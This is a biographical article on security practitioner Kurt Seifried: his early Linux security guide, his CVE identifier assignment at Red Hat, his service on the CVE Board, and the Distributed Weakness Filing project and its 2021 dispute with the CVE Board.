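# Kurt Seifried's career, from Linux security writing to the Cloud Security Alliance

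## Early Linux security writing and the naming of software flaws

Kurt Seifried is a computer security practitioner who has spent much of his career on the question of who gets to assign official numbers to newly found software flaws. He became known around 2000 for a free guide to securing Linux, the open-source operating system, and later assigned thousands of those numbers at the software company Red Hat. He now works on innovation at the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing and AI.

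### The Linux Administrator's Security Guide

Seifried started using Linux in July 1994 and made his name with the *Linux Administrator's Security Guide* (1999). Its version history dates the first draft to 1 April and the public release to 27 April. By 22 July the guide had reached version 0.1.6 and 178 pages. He said he wrote it because nobody else had, and gave it away to reach the largest possible audience.

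The first licence for Seifried's *Linux Administrator's Security Guide* let anyone distribute exact copies but gave no permission to change the text. Distributors could charge for the disk, for teaching or for a warranty, but not for the text itself or for access to it over a network. The later web edition, hosted by the security news site SecurityPortal, carried the OpenContent licence, an early licence for free documents that also allowed altered copies. The switch happened sometime between July 1999 and 2001. The guide began on Seifried's own website before SecurityPortal hosted it, and other sites kept copies, including the Linux Documentation Project, a volunteer library of Linux manuals, and the Illinois State Museum.

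The guide opens with an inventory that the administrator makes before touching any software. It lists what the organisation has (mail server, accounting records, cabling, phone system), what could happen to each item, and how likely that is. Seifried estimates that network scans are certain to happen every day and that physical intrusion is rare, though he adds that a hostile employee with wire cutters could do a lot of damage in a telecom closet. Most of the security problems he had seen came from poor education and communication, which no product would fix. He therefore advises administrators to keep ordinary users off servers, give each person the least access the job requires, make backups, and check regularly for unplanned changes.

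Seifried covers passwords in more detail. Unix-like systems keep their accounts in a file that every user must be able to read, because even the command that lists files looks things up in it. The system therefore runs each password through a one-way function, called a hash, and stores only the result. At login, it hashes what the user types and compares the two results. An attacker could copy the file, hash a long list of likely words and look for matches, and by 1999 computers were fast enough to make this effective. Seifried cited a survey in which a quarter of passwords were cracked in under an hour and 4 percent of users had chosen their own name as their password.

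He offered two remedies. A stronger hash makes each guess take more computation, and "shadow" passwords move the hashes into a second file that only root, the administrator account with full control of the system, can read. The 2001 edition of the chapter, Seifried's *Linux User Authentication*, discusses their limits more openly. A new hash can break logins on networks that mix Linux with older Unix systems, and no hash can protect a password as weak as "dog". Shadow passwords protect the hashes only until an attacker gains root access or finds a carelessly written program running with it. MD5, the hash he preferred in 1999, is no longer adequate for passwords.

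An administrator who changed how a system stored passwords had to rebuild every program that checked them. Seifried's undated web chapter *Authentication* recommends Pluggable Authentication Modules (PAM), a layer of software between programs and the password check. With PAM, the administrator adds one module and edits a configuration file, without changing the programs. Seifried thought this was a strong reason for every Linux vendor to ship PAM, and by 2001 he believed that all the major ones did.

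Seifried told administrators never to manage a system with Telnet, the old standard tool for logging in to a distant machine. Telnet sends the user name, the password and everything typed afterwards as readable text, so anyone listening on the network can collect them. He listed encrypted replacements such as SSH.

His best-argued advice concerns firewalls, which filter traffic between networks. Whoever writes a firewall's rules must decide what happens to traffic that no rule mentions. In *Firewalling*, Seifried recommended refusing it, a policy he called default denial, because it copes better with human error. In his example, an administrator who runs a web server behind a firewall installs a file-transfer (FTP) server at three in the morning so that colleagues can upload files, and forgets to update the firewall rules. The FTP software is an old version with a security hole. If the firewall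 allows unmentioned traffic, the whole Internet can reach the new server and somebody breaks in. Under default denial, neither outsiders nor the colleagues can reach it, so the same mistake causes only an annoyance, which the colleagues quickly report.

Seifried's own sample scripts did not always follow this advice. The 2001 version of the chapter, Seifried's *Linux Firewalling Overview*, repeats the three-in-the-morning story and then gives a short script that accepts incoming traffic by default, which is roughly the policy Seifried warned against. The script opens the ports (numbered entry points) for remote login, mail and name lookup, and rejects the rest of the range from 1 to 1024. It would have blocked traffic to the forgotten FTP server, which listens on port 21, but not to a forgotten MySQL database on port 3306.

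### From SecurityPortal to iSIGHT Partners

Introducing an interview with Seifried for the news site Linux Today, Webster (2000) wrote in *Linux.com* that the guide "landed him a job" at SecurityPortal. In the interview, Seifried named the company's founders as Kirk and Mary Shroyer and Jim Reavis, who later co-founded the CSA. The interview, Alami's *An Interview With Kurt Seifried* (2000), appeared on 8 March 2000 and describes him as writing about security and managing Linux security projects for SecurityPortal, so he had joined by then, though the exact date is unclear.

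In November 2000 Pearson published *Real World Linux Security*, a handbook by the Unix veteran Bob Toxen. The book lists "Kurt Seifried, Sr. Analyst, SecurityPortal" first among its six technical reviewers. It covers much of the same ground as the guide, but devotes over 60,000 words to preparing for, detecting and recovering from break-ins. Toxen estimated that between 5 and 25 percent of administrators who had secured their Linux machines would still have to deal with one.

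In a post titled *Linux Administrator's Security Guide (LASG) updated* on 3 September 2001, Seifried told readers of Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, that he was rewriting the guide after "many months (ok, years) of inactivity". Eight chapters were ready, and over thirty chapters and sub-chapters were still to come. He again gave his own website as the address. It is not certain whether he had left SecurityPortal by then.

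The dates of his next two jobs are also uncertain. MITRE, the corporation that runs the flaw-naming program described below, said in a November 2015 notice that he worked at iDefense, then iSIGHT Partners, then Red Hat. The first two companies sold intelligence about security threats. An interview places him on the technical team at iDefense, by then part of VeriSign, and Webster's *Linux.com* item (2006) dates that interview to December 2006. He joined Red Hat in 2011, so he most likely worked at iSIGHT Partners between those two dates.

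Stutz's iDefense-era *Interview with Linux security expert Kurt Seifried* shows that some of the guide's advice had become standard practice. Most vendors had replaced Telnet with OpenSSH, a free version of SSH, and Red Hat now shipped its mail server closed to outside connections. But Seifried called code quality "abysmal" and found it embarrassing that programmers still made twenty-year-old mistakes. Asked whether every administrator now had to be a security expert, he answered "Sadly yes", and blamed operating systems that nobody could put online safely without such knowledge. His most important tip for the average administrator was to run the automatic updater. He said new software has holes too, but attackers can download ready-made code to exploit the old ones.

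### Why a flaw needs one name

Seifried also told Stutz about a mailing list he hoped to start, which would combine the security notices of all the Linux vendors. He expected a lot of overlap, since the vendors mostly ship the same software. If four vendors announced a fix for a mail server in the same week, each in its own words, a reader would have trouble telling whether they had fixed four different holes or the same one.

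The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which started in 1999, is meant to settle this by giving each publicly known flaw one identifier that vendors, researchers and scanning tools can all use. Writing for Red Hat ahead of a 2017 conference talk, Seifried dated his involvement to "2001 or so?", which would be around the time he was rewriting the guide. According to MITRE's notice, he started working on CVE at iDefense. Both accounts can be right only if he was already at iDefense in about 2001, and neither dates that job.

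A CVE identifier such as CVE-2024-1234 consists of the prefix CVE, a year and a serial number of at least four digits. The year is when somebody reserved the number or made the flaw public, so a flaw can be older than the year in its identifier. The serial number only distinguishes one flaw from another, and a higher number does not mean that a flaw was discovered later or is more serious. Until 2014 the serial number had exactly four digits, which limited the program to 9,999 identifiers a year.

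MITRE, a US non-profit corporation, runs the CVE program with US government funding. It maintains the list, approves others to assign identifiers, and can assign them itself when a flaw is outside everyone else's scope. Seifried called it "the ultimate authority for all things CVE".

The CVE Board, which also dates from 1999, oversees the program but does not assign CVE numbers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board* page, the Board advises on the program's product coverage, sources, operation and future direction. In August 2021 its members came from companies such as Microsoft, Cisco and Red Hat, from US government agencies and from universities. The program keeps public archives of the Board's meetings and email discussions. The Board was still called the CVE Editorial Board when Seifried joined in 2015.

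The CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) do most of the daily work. A CNA is an organisation or person allowed to assign identifiers within an agreed scope, often its own products. Seifried's post for Red Hat mentions the Apache Foundation, the software company TIBCO and the researcher Larry Cashdollar.

In an invented example set in March 2024, a researcher named Ana finds that libpixwell, a free library that other programs use to open pictures, doesn't check the width written at the start of an image file. A false width makes the library write past the end of the memory it has set aside, and an attacker can use that to run code on the victim's machine. She reports this privately to the library's maintainers. Ten days later Ben, who has never heard of libpixwell, tells a browser company that its browser crashes on certain pictures. The browser contains a copy of the library. Ana reported an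 unchecked width and Ben reported a crash, so nobody could tell from the wording alone that they had found the same flaw.

The maintainers are not a CNA, so they ask one whose scope covers the library, a Linux vendor that ships it. An analyst there checks that the report describes a single, real security flaw that has no number yet. She then reserves an identifier, say CVE-2024-990001. At this stage the public list shows the number without details, but the people preparing fixes can use it among themselves. The browser's developers trace Ben's crash to libpixwell, contact the maintainers and adopt the same number.

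On an agreed day, the maintainers release a corrected version and the CNA publishes the CVE record. The record contains a description of the flaw, the affected product and versions, and at least one link to a public reference, in this case the maintainers' announcement. The Linux vendors and the browser company cite CVE-2024-990001 in their notices. An administrator who reads all the notices can see that there is one flaw to fix in two places, and a scanning tool can search for it by number.

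If the browser's developers never trace the crash, their company, which may well be a CNA itself, could in good faith give Ben's report a second identifier. The list would then hold two records of the same mistake until somebody noticed, kept one number and marked the other as rejected. MITRE's 2015 notice credits Seifried with spotting duplicates in earlier years, and quotes him as glad that the problem "has largely gone away".

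## Red Hat Product Security and the CVE Board

When Seifried joined Red Hat in 2011, a major part of his job was assigning CVE identifiers, which he took over from his colleague Josh Bressers. Bressers recalls in Open Source Security's *It's time to fix CVE* (2021) that he once assigned identifiers to most open source vulnerabilities. The handover probably happened around the end of 2011. On 27 December, Seifried asked in *closed-list* (2011) to join the private mailing lists where software distributors discuss unpublished flaws, partly to speed up CVE assignment. A week later, Bressers wrote in *Closed list unsubscribe* (2012) that he had left the closed list and was working on a new group at Red Hat that would deal with security more proactively.

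### From a mailing list to an identifier

People could request a CVE number for a public open source flaw by writing to oss-security, an open mailing list that Red Hat had helped to start. Flaws under embargo, which those involved had agreed to keep secret until a fix was ready, belonged on the private distros list. Bressers made a similar distinction in *Red Hat Builds New Community Around Security*, telling InternetNews that oss-security would not compete with oCERT, an emergency team that specialised in embargoed problems. The private list also handled software other than Linux itself. In September 2013 Seifried (2013), in *Request for CVE Identifiers*, replied there to a request about Moodle, a program for running online courses.

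A typical public request concerned Mibew Messenger, a live chat program for websites. On 31 January 2012, Henri Salo wrote to oss-security that a newly reported problem in Mibew seemed to need an identifier. He linked to the original Bugtraq notice, an advisory from the security firm Codseq, and entries in two vulnerability databases, OSVDB and Secunia. The reports described cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's script in another visitor's browser. The next day, in the thread *Mibew messenger multiple XSS* (2012), Seifried told Salo to use CVE-2012-0829.

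OSVDB had classed the problem as cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a command the user never intended. Seifried wrote in a postscript that the advisory mentioned such an attack but did not really show it. Steve Christey (2012) of MITRE followed up the same day, adding that an attacker might be able to run code, depending on how the program handled its settings. The classification mattered because two different types of flaw normally get two CVE numbers.

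Seifried could answer within a day because Red Hat kept a stock of unused identifiers, which MITRE handed out in blocks. For example, according to Seifried's *CVE-HOWTO* (2016), MITRE gave Red Hat the hundred numbers from CVE-2015-0201 to CVE-2015-0300 on 14 November 2014, and the company had used about half of them by late January. The creation date in a CVE record can therefore be months earlier than the discovery of the flaw.

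Along with that guide, Seifried published the procedure that Red Hat's own analysts followed. The analyst first decides whether the report describes any vulnerabilities and, if so, how many. The analyst then takes that many numbers from the stock, checks that no colleague has used them, and enters them in Red Hat's bug tracker. If the flaw is public, the analyst posts the number to oss-security so that MITRE and everyone else can see it. If it is embargoed, the analyst replies only to the requester and, if the request came through the distros list, to that list.

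To decide whether a flaw should get a CVE, Seifried asked whether it lets an attacker cross a trust boundary, which means gaining access or powers the attacker should not have, or crashing something the attacker should not be able to crash. If a program overflows its memory when it reads a badly written configuration file that only root can edit, the bug is worth fixing but gets no CVE, because the attacker would already need full control of the machine. A product does get a CVE if it advertises a firewall that allows only SSH but lets other traffic through, even if nothing is using the other ports. Seifried warned that what counts as a vulnerability keeps changing. Default passwords were once acceptable, and by late 2014 analysts were starting to count unprotected software updates over plain HTTP as a vulnerability. In *Saving CVE Open Source Part 2*, part of his Red Hat series, he advised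 that if nobody can clearly say what bad thing an attacker could do, the problem is probably not a vulnerability, or nobody understands it well enough yet.

Seifried was also strict about what requesters had to tell him. In March 2012 a requester named Mark, who was still waiting for a CVE number from MITRE, asked for one on oss-security without giving details. Seifried (2012) refused to assign one until he had the affected versions, a brief description and, if there was a fix, the version that contained it. He explained that without these he could not tell whether MITRE had already numbered the same flaw. He called this a "race condition", a programmer's term for a fault that depends on which of two processes finishes first. Mark objected that the problem might be that CNAs handled requests differently, not that requesters needed educating, and Seifried replied, "We're working on it".

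Mark had a point, since nobody had explained the rules properly. Seifried said in the same discussion that he needed to finish documenting how the system worked and why, and added that "we're not insane". By January 2015 he had a guide for requesters on a Red Hat web page, and *CVE HOWTO* (Seifried, 2015) announced its move to GitHub, where readers could propose changes.

His precautions did not always work. In September 2013 he assigned two CVE numbers within a day of a request on oss-security, but MITRE had already numbered both flaws. MITRE rejected his numbers and kept its own, which it had published first and more people were using. Seifried admitted that he had not checked for existing numbers. He wrote that this had never been a problem before and that he had not known MITRE was assigning more numbers to public open source flaws.

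### One flaw or several

In the guide, Seifried condensed MITRE's rules on counting flaws into what he called a "quick and dirty version". The analyst finds the root cause of each problem, then assigns different CVE numbers to problems that are in different programs, are of different types, or affect different ranges of versions.

In March 2012 the makers of TYPO3, a system for managing websites, announced several flaws in one bulletin. Seifried (2012) gave the problems separate CVE numbers. CVE-2012-1607 covered a script that could reveal the site's database name to anyone who opened it in a browser. CVE-2012-1608 covered a filter that was supposed to remove malicious scripts but missed those containing non-printing characters. These were different mistakes in different parts of the program, though an administrator might fix both with one update.

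Under the version rule, five Linux kernel flaws of the same type, CVE-2013-7267 to CVE-2013-7271, got separate identifiers even though one code change fixed them all. The faulty files had entered the kernel at different times, so the flaws affected slightly different versions.

MITRE also gave flaws of the same type separate identifiers if different researchers had found them, a rule that Seifried's short version leaves out. An advisory for Drupal, another website system, listed only CVE-2013-0181 for two such flaws. Christey (2013), in *Confused with Drupal CVEs*, explained that MITRE had since split them for this reason. The number of CVE identifiers therefore depends on who found the programming mistakes and when the code was written, as well as on how many mistakes there were.

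Following the rules would sometimes produce far too many identifiers. CVE-2009-3555 is a design flaw in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It affected many programs, but MITRE assigned one identifier for the protocol instead of several hundred for the programs. Seifried likewise recommended a single identifier for a common library copied into other software, as in the libpixwell example. His general advice was to "be pragmatic" and ask whether extra identifiers would reduce confusion or were merely pedantic.

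### Why Red Hat numbered other people's flaws

Red Hat did not write Mibew or TYPO3, but it sold a Linux system built largely from other people's open source software, so it needed a reliable way to tell which flaws affected its customers. When a member of oss-security argued in March 2012 that numbering an already fixed flaw was mostly for the record, Seifried disagreed because dozens and sometimes hundreds of vendors still had to track it. In his guide, he urged people to get a CVE number before announcing a flaw, so that everyone who wrote about it would not have to go back and add the number later. In January 2022, the CVE Program (2022) announced a larger role for Red Hat in managing the assignment of CVE numbers.

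According to MITRE, by November 2015 Seifried had assigned 4,760 identifiers at Red Hat and was training colleagues to do the same. If he started at the end of 2011, that is about a hundred a month. He also helped moderate oss-security, the distros list and several other lists, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Kurt Seifried*. The biography also lists him as a board member of OVAL, a standard language for describing how to check a computer for known flaws, and as the CSA's Director of IT during the same period.

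### On the CVE Board

MITRE's welcome message of November 2015 quotes Seifried as seeing "some challenges, and some opportunities to improve the situation" for CVE and for information security in general. He already knew the main challenge, a growing backlog of CVE requests. In February 2015, in *Current outstanding CVE requests* (Seifried, 2015), he had put his and his colleagues' unanswered requests into a shared spreadsheet and offered to help clear them.

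In his first month on the Board he raised the matter again. Seifried (2015) conceded that some requests were hopeless, such as his favourite example, people who sent a pile of random program crashes and asked for each one to be analysed and given a CVE number. The case before the Board looked different. Someone had asked MITRE for a number, then asked in public, and got no answer either time. Seifried offered to fill the gaps himself on oss-security, but pointed out that this would not fix the original problem at MITRE and would not work well for embargoed flaws.

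The Board he had joined rarely met. Between 8 January 2013 and 30 March 2016, the CVE Program's *Board Meetings & Discussion List Archives* lists one meeting, a face-to-face session in San Francisco in April 2015. It lists seventeen teleconferences from 30 March 2016 to the end of that year, and the Board has kept up a similar pace since. Members also discussed business by email, so work could continue between meetings. The timing does not prove that Seifried caused the change, since the backlog was putting pressure on everyone involved.

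He described the results in the first of his 2017 posts for Red Hat. The writer of that post mentions a talk he is giving with Kent Landfield of Intel, and the conference lists only Landfield and Seifried as speakers for that talk, *Saving CVE with OpenSource*, so the writer is Seifried. He wrote that CVE had shown signs of possible failure in 2015, and that after months of study he had come to see the delays as symptoms of deeper problems. Since then the Board had adopted a new charter for itself and new guidelines for CNAs, and MITRE had approved many new CNAs. The Board was also trying to make the process much faster. It wanted people to be able to request an identifier in less than five minutes and assigners to assign it in less than one. Seifried gave no figures on how close the program had come to these targets.

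More assigners would mean more beginners, and Seifried's answer was a system of "CVE Mentors", experienced people who would handle assignment for others and help less technical newcomers. He accepted that newcomers would make more mistakes on their own, but thought they could manage if they worked with the person who had found the flaw and could ask a more technical mentor for help. In late 2016, MITRE also began to let CNAs submit the descriptions in CVE records, which it had always researched and written itself.

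MITRE also moved requests from the mailing list to a web form, which some people on oss-security disliked. In a May 2017 thread, *How to request a CVE for open source projects* (2017), Marcus Meissner asked requesters to link to the code change that fixed each flaw, because distributors were finding it increasingly hard to match CVEs to the right place in the code. Another member, Kurt H. Maier, expected this to get worse now that MITRE had removed the list from the process and outsiders could no longer add to a request. Seifried replied that outsiders could add information through DWF, a community project he had started in 2016 that kept its data in a public repository. This helped only with the CVEs DWF handled, so Maier's complaint still applied to the rest.

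### Resignation

By 2021, much of the Board's work was setting policy for awkward cases. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting summary* (2021) records that on 6 January members discussed at length whether a badly chosen default password in a Docker image, a ready-made software package that other people build on, should get a CVE. They agreed to draft guidance, and one member, Pascal, offered to write it once MITRE had sent more information.

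Whether to assign CVEs to flaws in malicious software was harder to settle. In August 2020 Seifried asked why the program did not do so, and whether anyone had documented the reason or it was "lost in the ages of time". Art Manion of CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, recalled only that few users of CVE had wanted it. The discussion resumed in January in the email thread *CVE IDs for malware* (2021). Pascal Meunier of Purdue University argued that the program could not take on judging which software was malicious, and noted that a major corporation had once forcibly installed "malware" on its own customers' computers. Kathleen Noble of Intel replied that she was there to number flaws in legitimate products and not to make malware better. She asked the Board either to bring in outside experts or to vote. Chris Levendis of MITRE, who chaired the discussions, thought the program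 should assign the numbers but confirmed that the Board had never voted on it, and there was still no agreement five months after Seifried raised the question.

Seifried resigned from the Board that month over what he called "a lack of innovation and forward movement", as PortSwigger's *CVE slams DWF project for publishing CVEs* reports. His colleagues were still copying him on the malware thread on 25 January, so he may not have left until the last week of January.

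The evidence for his complaint is mixed. Four years after he wrote about one-minute assignment, the Board was still planning a service that would let CNAs send records straight to the database without manual review. But the spread of CNAs he had called for was well under way, and PortSwigger counted 169 of them a few months after he left.

The Board later gave him emeritus status, which it reserves for former members who have made "particularly significant contributions". He was one of eleven people with that status on the CVE Program's list of 24 August 2021, along with Christey, who had followed up on the Mibew request nine years earlier. It is unclear when the Board made the decision, but he was on the list even though the Board had publicly accused his revived DWF of misusing the CVE name that spring.

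## The Distributed Weakness Filing project and the dispute over CVE identifiers

Two months after joining the Board, Seifried was passing on complaints about MITRE. A researcher who had found flaws in Mac applications had waited weeks for a reply to his CVE request, and MITRE had also ignored the maintainer of the updating tool involved. In *More complaints about Mitre/CVE*, Seifried (2016) told the Board that this was "becoming a real problem" and asked whether there was any plan to deal with the backlog, or at least to reply to people.

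### The backlog

According to Softpedia's *Conspiracy theories arise as MITRE's CVE system fails to assign CVE identifiers* (2016), some researchers had waited months for a CVE identifier, and others had given up and published without one. Tim Brown, a member of oss-security, had spent about seven months trying to get an answer from anyone at MITRE, even a no. In *Concerns about CVE coverage shrinking*, Seifried (2016) wished Brown luck and said that he couldn't get answers himself, even as a Board member.

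Steve Ragan of the magazine CSO tried to measure how many known flaws lacked CVE identifiers. According to Black Duck's summary of his investigation, the vulnerability database VulnDB listed 14,914 flaws that became public in 2015, and 6,356 of them (about 43 percent) had no CVE identifier. The flaws without one included 33 in Microsoft products and 51 in medical devices. Ragan also found vendors using identifiers assigned to other companies' products. CVE-2014-8730 covered an encryption flaw in F5 products, but IBM, Cisco and HP all cited it for their own products, which needed separate identifiers.

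MITRE spokesperson Jennifer Lang answered in Black Duck's *Closing the CVE gap* that other databases define a vulnerability differently and so would reach a different total. Her objection to the exact figure is fair, but Board members agreed that there was a gap.

MITRE's CVE team admitted the delays in two notices in the CVE Program's *2016 News & Events (Archive)* (2016). On 11 March 2016 it reported "unprecedented demand" for identifiers. Ten days later it blamed the spread of Internet-connected devices and conceded it had been less prepared for the surge than it had hoped. It had already proposed one solution to the Board and withdrawn it after some members objected.

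### The first design

On 7 March 2016, before these notices, Seifried (2016) announced in *Distributed Weakness Filing (DWF) System* a community project that would assign identifiers itself. He wrote as an individual and not for Red Hat, mainly because his job there came with a seat on the CVE Board. Bressers, Larry Cashdollar and Zachary Wikholm had joined him. They wanted identifiers to come from whoever was closest to the flaw, in a format as compatible with CVE as possible.

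The project kept everything in public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Separate repositories held the rules, the register of people allowed to assign numbers, and the database of entries. A fourth held copies of advisories and related files in case the original websites disappeared.

The people who assigned numbers were called DWF Numbering Authorities. To become one, a researcher or company security team submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a shared repository) with a name, an email address and a link to where it would publish its advisories. Under the DWF registry's rules, each authority got the same block of 1,000 numbers every year without having to ask for more, for example DWF-2016-34000 to DWF-2016-34999 and then DWF-2017-34000 to DWF-2017-34999. If two authorities numbered the same flaw, the number published first took precedence, and the database would point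 the other one to it.

There were four ways to get an identifier:

- Anyone with a CVE number could convert it by changing the prefix, so that CVE-2000-1234 became DWF-2000-1234.
- A numbering authority could assign one to its own finding.
- Anyone else could ask an authority, ideally one connected with the faulty software.
- Failing that, they could ask DWF directly, by pull request or email.

The conversion rule let users switch to DWF without losing any existing CVE numbers. But it only worked as long as the two systems never used the same number for different flaws, and Seifried asked people to report any conflicts they saw.

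### A pilot inside CVE

Within weeks, in April 2016, the rival DWF project proposed to join CVE as a Root CNA, a new kind of CNA that could also train and approve others beneath it. DWF and its subordinates would use each year's numbers from 1000000 to 1999999, far above anything MITRE was likely to reach. The proposal described this as a "fail fast" experiment that could lead to other Roots for particular countries or technologies if it succeeded.

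MITRE accepted the plan as a pilot but did not want to call it an integration of the two systems. MITRE's *DWF CNA Planning Discussion Points* (2016) listed twelve questions for the Board, the first of which was how to tell whether the pilot had worked. Others were who should answer a requester who wrote to both DWF and MITRE, and who would write descriptions if DWF supplied none. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and product names to CVE records, had already warned that records with little detail would mean much more work. Adding DWF's numbers to the main list would make them easier to find, but harder to remove if the pilot failed. MITRE also wanted an end date, because without one the pilot might continue in "a semi-permanent state".

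The CVE Program announced DWF as a CNA for open source software on 24 May 2016. Kerner's *Distributed Weakness Filing System Enhances CVE Disclosures* (2016) reports that DWF had logged its first official number, CVE-2016-1000000, six days earlier. At first MITRE only marked DWF's numbers as reserved, while lawyers for MITRE and Red Hat sorted out the licensing of the data. In October, MITRE's *DWF CVE ID Descriptive Content* (2016) announced that the CVE List now included descriptions written by DWF, and warned that they could look quite different from MITRE's own.

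In Red Hat's *Saving CVE with Open Source*, Seifried compared the project to a chicken restaurant near his home. The owners had learned from running three one-day "pop-ups" in borrowed restaurants before opening their own. DWF was meant to test ways of assigning numbers just as cheaply, and to "poke the CVE system (gently)". He thought it had worked, because the people running CVE had been receptive to change.

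### Why the first version stalled

DWF did less well as a service. Its *CVE Assignment HOWTO* has assigners make much the same judgements as Red Hat's analysts did, and also check how many correct requests the requester has made before. The work was still mostly manual. DWF also could not handle embargoed flaws, because it had no secure storage for them and every request became public as soon as it had a number. Requesters therefore could not follow Seifried's own advice to get a number before announcing a flaw.

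Early attempts at automation "did not work as hoped", Seifried told Red Hat, and the plan shifted to creating more CNAs. In February 2017, when people on oss-security were angry that they could no longer request CVE identifiers by mailing list, he wrote to the Board that DWF was about to roll out its mentors and several CNAs. He also suggested a one-page explanation of the new process, which Coffin (2017) promised to draft on behalf of MITRE's CVE team.

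Two months later, an early supporter who signed only as "b" wrote to the Board's list in *DWF can go from red to a very dark orange* (2017) to complain that DWF had not assigned anything for several months. It had also replaced its yearly table, which showed each flaw's product, type and discoverer, with a separate data file for each flaw, so readers had to open the files one by one. The writer wondered whether DWF was losing sight of its original goal.

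The CVE Board (2018) heard in July that Seifried was working on some new CNAs and fixing problems that one of them had found. In November the CVE Board (2018) noted that it still had to discuss how to run Root CNAs more effectively and what part MITRE should play. Seifried and Chris Coffin had half an hour on the 12 December agenda to discuss DWF's status as a Root CNA and the "way forward". By 2021 DWF was no longer a CNA.

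In a 2021 account for Open Source Security, Bressers said the biggest reason DWF failed was that it had tried to follow CVE's rules, "which ended up strangling the project to death". He said it had never become a real open source community, only a repository of handmade records that Seifried maintained alone. This fits the manual procedure. But CVE's rules did not force DWF to change its data format or leave its automation unfinished, and a project with one main worker would probably have had trouble under any rules. LWN's *Resurrecting DWF* (2021) said the first version "never really got off the ground", which is a little harsh, since some of its numbers did enter the official list.

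### The 2021 relaunch

Seifried and Bressers announced DWF's return on 7 March 2021, five years to the day after the first announcement, in the Open Source Security Podcast's *DWF is back Welcome to community powered CVE*. Seifried was no longer on the Board, and this time they did not ask for MITRE's approval.

A researcher who wanted a CVE number filled in a short form at iwantacve.org. A bot moved the data from the form into a public repository and gave the request a temporary number with the prefix CAN, for "candidate". After a volunteer checked and approved the request, the bot changed the prefix to CVE. Researchers who had made a few good submissions joined an allowlist and received CVE numbers immediately. Bressers wanted to eventually remove people from the process entirely, and saw no reason why a number should take more than ten seconds. The first number was CVE-2021-1000000, which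 went to a researcher who had found the site while its makers were still testing it.

Bressers argued that the CVE program had stopped growing while the security industry grew quickly. Companies that sold security scanners were inventing their own identifiers because getting a CVE number often wasn't worth the trouble. He also objected that the CNA system lets software makers decide which of their own flaws deserve a number, so a researcher who disagrees has few options. He expected critics to say that a community would produce poor records. He answered that the official records were not very good either, and that people had once made the same criticism of Wikipedia.

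He also expected a fight. He wrote that MITRE had called the pair "pirates" and believed it had a monopoly on identifiers in the CVE format. He described the project as "good trouble", a phrase he borrowed from the civil rights leader John Lewis.

### The Board's objections

The CVE Board wrote to Seifried and Bressers on 2 April 2021. In the passages that PortSwigger quotes, the Board said that DWF had published at least eight records without being an approved CNA, which confused CVE's contributors and users. The Board said this could "undermine public trust in the entire CVE system", whatever numbers DWF chose. It also called the practice a misappropriation of the CVE brand, unfair competition and possibly an abuse of MITRE's registered trademark. It asked DWF to stop issuing CVE numbers and rename the existing ones, and invited it to apply to become a CNA again.

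On 27 May, the Board announced in the CVE Program's *News & Events* (2021) that DWF's numbers were "not valid CVE IDs" and would not appear in the CVE List. PortSwigger's article presents the April letter as a follow-up to this announcement, but the letter came first, and the announcement refers to "previous communications".

The trademark claim is hard to assess. On 9 June the CVE Program recorded in its Board minutes that an application for the CVE trademark was still under review. MITRE may have held an earlier registration, but it is unclear from the minutes whether the letter referred to that registration or to the application.

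DWF responded to concerns about confusion by saying that its numbers started at one million, while the official ones reached about 17,000 a year. If CNAs ever came close, DWF would move up to two million. When an LWN reader asked about flaws that already had an official number, joshbressers (2021) replied in *Resurrecting DWF* that DWF would mark its own number as a duplicate and refer to MITRE's.

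This would have stopped the two systems from giving the same number to different flaws, but the Board's complaint was broader. An administrator who saw CVE-2021-1000000 in a security notice and looked it up in the official list would find nothing, and could not tell from the number why. CVE-2016-1000000 had the same form and came from a project of the same name, but it was official. DWF could have avoided the problem by using its own prefix, as its first design did, but Bressers wanted the CVE prefix because he thought people already used "CVE" to mean any vulnerability.

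### Speed and growth

Both sides agreed that one organisation could not assign an identifier to every flaw. The CVE Board had concluded in the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* that the program must be federated and that identifiers should come faster and from more places. The two sides disagreed about who should decide which assigners to trust, and whether anyone had to decide.

A day after LWN reported the relaunch, Mark Cox of the Apache Software Foundation's security team replied that CNAs already had what DWF was promising. Posting as mjcox (2021), in *Resurrecting DWF*, he wrote that Apache could get a new CVE number instantly through an automated service, and that its finished records appeared on MITRE's site within an hour or two of submission, even at weekends. The CVE program had released a version of this service in December 2020, three months before DWF returned.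 Cox's reply is convincing about speed, but it applied only to CNAs. DWF's form was for independent researchers, who otherwise still had to persuade a CNA or use MITRE's web form.

Between April and June 2021, the CVE Program announced new CNAs including huntr.dev, Patchstack, Wordfence and Fluid Attacks, all of which could assign CVE identifiers to flaws in other people's software. Researchers whose reports a vendor had dismissed now had more places to request an identifier, though each of these CNAs limited what it would cover.

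The number of CNAs grew from 23 in April 2016 to 47 that December, 159 when Bressers wrote his post, and 182 by September 2021. Bressers called 159 "unacceptably low", but most of the growth had come in the five years since he and Seifried started DWF. The timing is consistent with Seifried's claim that the project had woken CVE up, but the backlog would have pushed MITRE to recruit more CNAs anyway.

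Bressers expected slightly fewer than 16,000 identifiers for 2021, and thought a healthy program would have more than 23,000. The program published about 20,000 records that year, which falls between the two figures. The comparison is not exact, because he counted identifiers by the year in their names, not the year of publication. People often publish a CVE-2020 number in 2021 or later, so a graph drawn in March 2021 was bound to make the most recent year look low. Bressers mentioned this delay but thought it made little difference.

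The decline he feared did not happen. Speakers in the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) put the past year's total at 46,959 records, almost three times his forecast for 2021. More records do not prove that the program now covers most flaws, since nobody knows how many still go without a number. But a federated program that still had a central list did grow, which Bressers had doubted. By 2025 open source developers could get a number by becoming a CNA, going through GitHub or Red Hat, or using the public web form, according to OpenSSF's *Vulnerability Enumeration Conundrum* (2025).

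### Reliance on one authority

In April 2025 the program's dependence on a single sponsor became a more serious problem than its speed. MITRE warned the Board in a letter that its contract to run CVE would expire on 16 April, according to The Stack's *CVE vulnerability program may collapse imminently* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the program, extended the funding by 11 months. Shostack, a founder of CVE who followed the events day by day, wrote in *A few thoughts on CVE* that people close to the matter blamed complications in renewing the contract, not a lack of support for CVE.

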